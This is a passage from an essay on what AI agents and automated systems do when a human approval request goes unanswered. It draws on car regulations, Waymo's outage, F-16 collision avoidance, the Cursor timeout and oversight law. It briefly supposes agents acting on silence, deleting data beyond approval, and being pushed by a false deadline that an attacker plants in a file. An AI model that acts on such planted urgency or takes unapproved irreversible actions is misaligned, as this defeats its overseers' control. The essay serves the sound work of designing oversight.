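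The owner can agree to this beforehand with a standing rule that pauses the import if nobody has answered by 4 a.m. The request to enlarge the disk stays open, and the owner can approve it at 10. Unlike with a veto window, the unanswered proposal never runs. A milder action that the owner has explicitly approved runs instead. Under the break-even rule, waiting now does so little harm that nobody has to guess whether the owner wants a bigger disk.

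An irreversible fallback is sometimes the better choice. If the import couldn't be interrupted, the owner might agree in advance to let the system enlarge the disk once, by a limited amount, because an oversized disk does less damage than four hours without orders.

### A car whose driver doesn't respond

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines such a fallback for cars with automated lane keeping, in which a system steers the car and controls its speed for long periods without driver input. It applies at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

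When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over. If the reason is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. If the reason is unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the demand must come as soon as the system detects it.

| Time after the demand starts | What the system does |
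|---|---|
| Immediately | Keeps driving, perhaps more slowly, and suspends any films or other distractions on the car's displays |
| Within 4 seconds | Escalates the demand |
| After at least 10 seconds | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't taken over |
| Once the car has stopped | Leaves the hazard lights on and doesn't move off again without manual input |

The minimum risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill, normally with a target braking rate of no more than 4 metres per second squared. The system must choose the stopping place that reduces risk most in the circumstances. A car that can change lanes by itself may pull over to the hard shoulder, while other cars stop in their own lane. The driver can take over at any point.

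A car that holds 130 km/h for the full 10 seconds travels about 360 metres, then needs about another 160 to stop at that braking rate. The car would therefore have to start its takeover demand more than 520 metres before a motorway exit.

Neither of the simplest timeout defaults would work here. If the system blocked its own steering after 10 seconds, nobody would be driving the car. If it treated silence as permission to carry on, it would drive into conditions it can't handle. A controlled stop avoids both problems, although a stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard.

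Two exceptions shorten or remove the wait. After a severe failure, such as faulty brakes, the system may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without asking anyone, with full braking force if necessary.

The regulation also requires the system to check whether the driver is available before it needs them to take over. The system looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. An approval gate could similarly ask the owner at 6 p.m. to confirm who will answer overnight, so that a request at 2 a.m. isn't the first sign that nobody is available.

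These figures come from the version that took effect in January 2023, which has since been amended. One amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), concerns restart terminology and lane changes, not the 10-second rule. The United Nations also lists amendments from January 2026, so a manufacturer would need to check the figures against the latest text.

### When the stopped cars are in the way

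On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some of the resulting delays worsened congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

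Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, as saying that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when unsure. He called the event an "operational management failure" and didn't think the cars' software had failed.

A modest overload is enough to cause long delays. Suppose 20 staff each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total, and requests arrive at 60 a minute during an outage. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. A shorter timeout doesn't help if the car's fallback is to stay where it is.

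Stopping may be a reasonable fallback for one car but a bad one for hundreds. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars obstructing streets during an earthquake, flood or fire. The San Francisco outage also disrupted mobile networks, and a disaster that produces many requests may easily cut off the people who would answer them.

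A builder who lists what continues while the system waits should include every other copy of the system that is waiting for the same reason. If a company's 300 agents all pause when the message service fails, they may leave 300 files locked and 300 jobs unfinished.

Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It also began giving the cars more information about outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights with less hesitation. That change moves part of the decision from a person to rules set in advance.

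In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object. Two months before the vote, *ADS* (2026), from the engineering body SAE, pointed out that the draft didn't require a report when a car reaches its fallback state but has stopped in an unsafe place. If that gap remains, the statistics may omit cases such as a car stopping across the entrance to a fire station.

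### The fighter that pulls up by itself

Sometimes the person can't answer a request. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor kept calling "Two recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds to impact, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed by itself.

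Software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved the student's life. It constantly compares the path of an automatic recovery with a digital map of the terrain. When that path is about to touch the ground, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

The Air Force had first tried warning pilots and leaving them to act. According to Air Force Magazine, six manual warning systems added to the F-16 had not changed its accident rate per flight hour. Warnings couldn't help an unconscious pilot. They also had to come early enough for a conscious pilot to react, so they often sounded when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off.

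Auto GCAS avoids most false alarms by acting very late. In tests, pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from hitting the ground. The system takes over only when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, too little for the pilot to recover unaided.

The late timing also makes the pilot's silence informative, unlike that of a sleeping storage owner. A pilot who is conscious and aware of the ground would already have pulled up, so a failure to pull up is good evidence that something is wrong. The pilot's wishes are also hardly in doubt, because almost nobody wants to fly an undamaged aircraft into a hillside.

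Pilots keep some control and can disable the system. Converging arrows on the display and a sound briefly warn them, and pulling back on the stick adds to the automatic climb. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered at a higher altitude than he would have without helping. The Air Force installed the system and pilots fly knowing it is there, so people have decided in advance to allow the last-second manoeuvre.

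The designers ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements. The first requirement was that the system do no harm, such as putting the aircraft out of control, and the second was that it not interfere with low flying or combat. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* similarly ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense after the six failed warning systems, because Auto GCAS can't protect a pilot who has switched it off.

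Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and a tally reproduced by Defence Blog counts 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. The totals may date from different times.

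A count of saves doesn't include mistaken pull-ups, and it must be divided by flying hours to give a rate. The Air Force halted the programme's development in the 1990s because of a study of accident data, until Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the study in 2003 and found that it had left out flying hours. Once he added them, the pattern of deaths from ground collisions became clear.

Even this well-tested fallback suits only some situations. A sudden climb could put the jet in the path of another aircraft, so the Air Force developed a companion system with nine different escape manoeuvres. It then had to prevent the companion system from steering the jet towards the ground. Engineers think a heavily loaded C-130 transport might do better to turn away from a mountain than to climb over it.

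### Half-finished migrations

Stopping partway through a software task can be harmful, just as stopping a car in the middle of a motorway can be. Suppose an agent is replacing the single "name" field in a million customer records with separate fields for first and last names. After converting 600,000 records, it finds one that it can't split and asks the owner what to do. If it stops there, any program that reads the new fields will find them missing for the other 400,000 customers.

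The usual fallback for such a migration is to return to the last state in which all the records were consistent with each other. Many databases can do this automatically if the agent runs the migration as a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all.

A long transaction can block other users, so developers often divide a large database migration into stages. The agent adds the new fields and fills them in while every program continues to use the old field. It then switches the programs to the new fields, and finally deletes the old one. The agent can stop after any stage and leave a working database. An approval gate belongs before the last stage, because only that stage destroys information.

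Rolling back isn't always safe. In the earlier example of an agent that had moved a live database to a new server, customers might already have placed orders there, and returning to the old server would lose them. The system should check for new records before rolling back. If it finds some, a better fallback is to keep both servers running, send all new orders to one of them, and leave the final switch to the owner.

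### Isolating a machine or wiping it

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a monitoring program reports a server sending customer records to an unknown address. If an intruder is responsible, more records may leak with every minute of waiting, and nobody can undo a leak. Wiping the server would stop the leak but also destroy the server's data and the evidence of how the intruder got in. Isolating the server, by cutting every network connection except one for investigators, would also stop the leak, and a person could reconnect it in minutes.

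Suppose the alarm is right one time in five, a real leak costs $10,000 an hour, and isolation costs $500 an hour in lost service. Over eight hours, waiting costs $16,000 on average, while isolation costs $4,000. If the server holds $100,000 worth of records with no backup, wiping it costs at least that much whether or not the alarm is right.

With figures like these, the company can authorise isolation in advance, even though most of the alarms are false, and still require a person to approve a wipe. An isolated server can't send anything out, so the decision to wipe it can wait until morning.

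The advance approval has to specify which servers it covers. Isolating a server that runs hospital equipment could injure somebody, so the company should exclude such servers. An attacker who learns how to trigger the alarm could also use it to shut down a whole website. Capping the number of servers the system may isolate in one night would limit that damage, and any further alarms would go to a person on call.

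### Cursor's 15-second expiry

Refusing a request by default can also leave a system in a riskier state. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a Cursor user describes asking the agent to work in planning mode, in which it draws up a plan before changing any code. The user switched to another task and returned to find a message from the agent saying they had rejected planning mode. They had received no notification of the request.

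According to a reply in the same thread, approvals for switching modes expire after 15 seconds. If one expires while the user is working in another window, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch, even when the user's own instructions asked for planning mode. The complaint is about version 3.14.7, so mode switches still expired after Cursor had reportedly stopped ordinary questions from expiring in version 3.10.

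This gate failed closed in the narrow sense that the switch didn't happen without approval, but blocking the switch left the agent in a mode with fewer restraints. The same problem would arise if nobody answered a request to revoke a stolen password or pause a faulty payment program. To pick the cautious default, a builder has to compare the states in which approval and refusal would leave the system.

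For mode switches, a sensible rule would let the agent enter a more restrictive mode without asking but require approval to leave it. The reply suggests selecting planning mode before submitting the prompt, which avoids the request. It also mentions a setting that approves mode changes automatically, but the setting applies to every change, so a user who turns it on to let the agent enter planning mode also lets it leave without approval. Notifications can alert the user but don't extend the 15-second limit.

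If an AI system enters planning mode unasked, a user who wanted finished code by morning might find only a plan. But approving that plan is easier than sorting out a night's worth of changes they never wanted.

### Do emergencies justify acting on silence?

Supporters of veto windows could cite these examples. If a fighter jet can pull up without the pilot's consent, and a server can go offline while its owner sleeps, perhaps an agent should be free to act without approval whenever delay is dangerous.

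The examples support something much narrower than a general rule for emergencies, which would authorise whatever the agent happened to propose. In each case, people chose the response beforehand and could examine it in calm conditions. If a driver ignores the transition demand, the car makes a controlled stop instead of treating silence as permission to drive on. Auto GCAS performs one task and then returns control. The database owner agreed to a pause in the import, so an unanswered request doesn't entitle the agent to delete logs.

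Such a rule would also depend on who decides what counts as an emergency. If the agent decides, it can treat any request as urgent, by mistake or because an attacker has planted a false deadline in a file. The trigger should be a measurement that the agent can't alter, such as the free space reported by the storage service.

Unforeseen emergencies are a harder problem, because nobody can approve a fallback for a situation they haven't imagined. A few general fallbacks, such as pausing a job, saving a snapshot or calling a second person, cover many of these cases but not all. An agent might correctly conclude that only permanently deleting a volume will save a failing database, but a strict gate would block the deletion and the database would fail.

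A company that accepts this loss assumes that such cases are rarer than false ones, which nobody has measured for storage agents. Accepting the loss is still reasonable for permanent deletions, because an agent's judgement in a situation nobody foresaw cannot have a test record like the 1,670 automatic recoveries behind Auto GCAS. After a real loss, the company can add a fallback for that situation, as Waymo did for power cuts.

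Each fallback also needs a limit on how often it can run. Adding 100 gigabytes of disk space once may be a minor expense, but a faulty program that keeps filling the disk could trigger the same expansion 20 times before morning. After the first expansion, the system should stop the program and call someone.

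## What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act and the US military's directive on autonomous weapons both require human oversight, but neither has a general rule for an approval request that nobody answers. In a few places, their wording implies what silence means. The Act's oversight rules are in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The weapons directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as 3000.09. A newer Pentagon instruction, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, requires human approval for some AI-written code.

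| Rule | What it demands | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, high-risk systems in general | Oversight, with the power to override and stop | No rule |
| Article 14, remote biometric identification | Prior confirmation by two people | No action (implied) |
| Directive 3000.09, inside the operator's limits | Human judgment over the use of force | No rule |
| Directive 3000.09, when the weapon can't stay inside them | Operator input before continuing | The attack ends (implied) |
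| Pentagon instruction, safety- or security-critical code | Prior review and approval | The change stays out (implied) |

### Oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment and critical infrastructure. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that clears out an ordinary company's cloud storage, but it could well cover one that screens job applicants.

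The people who oversee the agent must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the agent with a stop button or a similar procedure. These requirements don't make the agent wait for approval, even before an irreversible action. An employer could apparently comply by using an approval gate, a veto window or a stop control, as long as it suits the system's risks, autonomy and context.

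A short veto window overnight would still be hard to defend, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it is in use. If the rejections go out at 3 a.m., when the whole recruitment team is asleep, the employer would struggle to show that anyone was overseeing them. The employer might reply that the team can reverse a rejection in the morning, but that only works if the applicant hasn't accepted another job by then. Both arguments are untested, since the duties don't apply yet.

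The stop procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". If somebody stops the agent after it has sent 180 of 300 rejections, a safe state might mean holding the other 120 and listing who has already received one. The requirement applies only once a person intervenes, so it doesn't cover what the agent should do when nobody is there to stop it.

Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider, which supplies the system, must enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of this tendency. This is a low bar, which a provider might try to meet with a warning in the manual. The experiments on reviewers' attention give little reason to think that such a warning makes people catch many more bad requests.

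*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the duty hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For the recruitment agent, the provider can write the warning, but the employer decides whether one person reviews 20 or 2,000 rejections a day. The paper proposes that technical standards under the Act refer to current research and hold both parties accountable.

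### Two people for a biometric match

The Act comes closest to an approval gate in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule doesn't mention silence, but it forbids acting on a match unless two people confirm it. Suppose a stadium's camera matches a visitor to a list of banned fans. If one guard confirms the match and the other is on a break, the stadium can't turn the visitor away because of the match. A timeout that treated the second guard's silence as confirmation would break the rule.

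The second person helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If two guards each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, they will both confirm only 4% of them. If the same blurred picture misleads both guards in the same way, the figure could stay close to 20%. The Act requires separate verification, which should rule out a second guard who just countersigns, but it doesn't require the guards to use different evidence.

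The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so this exception removes the second check in some of the cases where people have most to lose. The ordinary oversight duties still apply.

### Later dates and draft guidance

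The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and critical infrastructure. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices or machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028. Companies therefore have more than a year before Article 14 becomes binding, and until then it is a guide to what the law will require.

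The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, help companies work out whether Article 14 will apply to them. Arthur Cox, another law firm, points out that involving a person in the decision doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. An employer can't avoid the rules by having someone approve each rejection of a job applicant, because the rules themselves require human oversight.

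These drafts concern classification, so a rule on timeouts would not naturally belong in them. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission plans further guidelines on compliance. Those could usefully explain whether a system that treats overnight silence as approval counts as effectively overseen.

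### A weapon that reaches its limits

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The department doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), somebody must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person in the loop for every attack.

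Because this consent comes early and covers a whole mission, its limits matter a great deal. The weapon must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander gives a drone 30 minutes to find and destroy a radar. The drone needs no further approval during that time. If it finds the radar after 29 minutes but can't reach it in time, it has to break off or ask the operator whether to continue. On a plain reading of the directive, it can't continue if the operator doesn't reply, so silence counts as refusal. But the directive sets no time limit for an answer and doesn't specify whether the drone then circles, lands or flies home.

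The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, concludes that the department can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, also points out that the new one softens the testing requirement. Testing must now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons behave as required, whereas the department previously committed to "ensure" it.

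Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Before development, the officials must verify that the design ends an engagement or requests input when it reaches its limits. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises as a loophole. A weapon must still end the engagement or request input at its limits, but it could enter service without the senior officials having checked that it does.

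Some defensive weapons don't need the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. The operator can stop an engagement but doesn't have to approve it first. Waiting for approval could let an incoming missile hit, so the department decides the response in advance.

The 2023 revision may have made that stop control harder to use. The old rules let a weapon skip the review only if it was in the same place as the people it defended. Now the weapon can be elsewhere on a network. Scharre notes that people beside a weapon can shut it down by hand if it malfunctions, which isn't possible when nobody is there.

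The department now describes a clear display as one that indicates which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. An operator with such a display should know whether doing nothing stops an attack or lets it proceed. Adding this information would be a small change that would improve many approval requests.

### When communications fail

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned vehicle and lost communications, it was not allowed to select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected.

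The 2023 version has no such rule and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon keeps much of the old rule, since it still covers only weapons meant to attack targets an operator has selected. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact therefore has an autonomous mode and needs the senior review, unless an exception applies.

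An autonomous weapon that has passed the review doesn't need a communications link to choose targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports a belief that such weapons would allow operations where communications are poor or absent, which is part of their appeal. The weapon still has to stay within its limits. If it reaches them while out of contact, it can't get operator input, so it has to end the engagement.

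The practical change may therefore be small, especially as officials could also approve autonomous weapons under the 2012 text. But the old sentence specified a behaviour that engineers could build and test. They now have to infer that behaviour from a definition, which seems worse for a situation as foreseeable as a lost radio link.

### Calls to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether it has been replaced. The department must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

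Human Rights Watch objects that the department has never made clear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who determines it. It also criticises the department for removing several references to "control". A department official replied that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that keeping only "judgment" was cleaner. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment.

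That is a fair reason for not fixing one level for every weapon, since a missile defence system has seconds to respond while a drone looking for a parked vehicle may have an hour. It is a weaker reason for not specifying what each weapon should do when its operator doesn't answer, because the department could require a stated default for each weapon without requiring the same one for all.

The directive would be of little help to the storage agent's owner, even in the military, because it doesn't apply to unarmed systems or cyberspace capabilities. It therefore doesn't cover a military software agent that deletes data or breaks into a network.

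### Approval for AI-written code

The Pentagon's software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software*, took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk reports that it treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A human must review and approve changes to functions critical to safety or security, and developers remain fully accountable for code they generate or modify with AI.

This requires prior consent, so a change that nobody has approved should stay out of the software. It selects changes by what they affect, not by whether they can be undone. That is sensible for code because a team can usually restore an earlier version, but the faulty one may do permanent damage in the meantime.

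Approving code is also different from approving what the code later does. If a developer approves a script that deletes unattached volumes, the script may run every night for a year without further approval. The approval then works like a standing rule, so the developer needs to consider every volume the script might delete, not just those it would delete today.

### Who answers for the action

None of these rules settles who is responsible when an agent acts on an approval request that has expired. The Pentagon's AI principles make its personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, which covers nearly everyone involved, but don't divide the blame among them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act divides oversight measures between provider and deployer but has no rule for a reviewer who approves requests without considering them or doesn't answer.

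A reasonable first question is who could have prevented the harm. Suppose the storage agent deletes volume 27 and the finance team loses its records. The deletion could have happened in several ways.

| Why the deletion ran | Who had most control over it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner read the request and approved it | The owner | The request as displayed, and the owner's answer |
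| The owner approved by reflex | The owner, and whoever decided how many requests to send | The time taken to answer, and how many requests came before |
| The request expired and the gate failed open | Whoever chose the timeout default | An "expired" status, and a history of the setting |
| A standing rule allowed it | Whoever wrote the rule | The rule's exact wording at that moment |
| An automated reviewer allowed it | Whoever chose the reviewer, and its vendor | The reviewer's version, its input and its decision |

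This is a judgement about control, not a statement of law. A court would also consider contracts, employment rules and what each party knew.

Approval by reflex is the hardest of these cases. The owner did say yes, and a gate would be pointless if nobody had to stand by their answers. But a company that sends one person 200 requests a day, knowing that people stop reading them, is causing careless approvals. If it then blames the owner, the gate has shielded the company from blame without protecting the volume. I would hold the owner mainly responsible when requests are rare and clear, and the company when they are frequent and unclear.

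If the owner was asleep, responsibility moves to the person who decided that silence would count as approval. If that was the vendor's default and the vendor didn't disclose it, as with the first Claude Code timer, the customer had no real chance to change it. Similarly, if silence blocks an action and the delay does harm, such as a database filling up overnight, responsibility moves to whoever was meant to choose a fallback.

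Just Security describes a case in which the facts change after a valid approval. A commander approves an attack by a swarm of drones on a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance flight had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks, or whether the commander would be held responsible for an unlawful attack on one.

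An approval gate that rechecks conditions before acting would detect that the formation had gone and require a new decision from the commander. Without that check, investigators would have to determine whether the commander had approved these tanks or a formation that no longer existed. They could tell only if the system had recorded what the commander saw and what the drones detected on arrival.

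Many logs can't support such distinctions. An entry that says only "approved" doesn't show whether the owner was careful or tired. The Pentagon's software instruction requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. Those records help trace a faulty model, but they wouldn't by themselves show who approved a change or how closely they reviewed it.

Response times can suggest that someone is approving requests by reflex, but they don't prove it. If the owner approved 60 requests in three minutes, they spent an average of three seconds on each and can't have read much. A single quick approval is weaker evidence, because the owner may have discussed the volume with the finance team that morning. Timing every answer is also workplace monitoring, so a company should tell its staff about it and limit who can see the results.

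The company also has to keep these records for longer than it might take someone to notice the loss. If the finance team opens volume 27 once a year and the company erases its approval logs after 90 days, nobody may be able to tell whether the owner approved the deletion or never answered the request.
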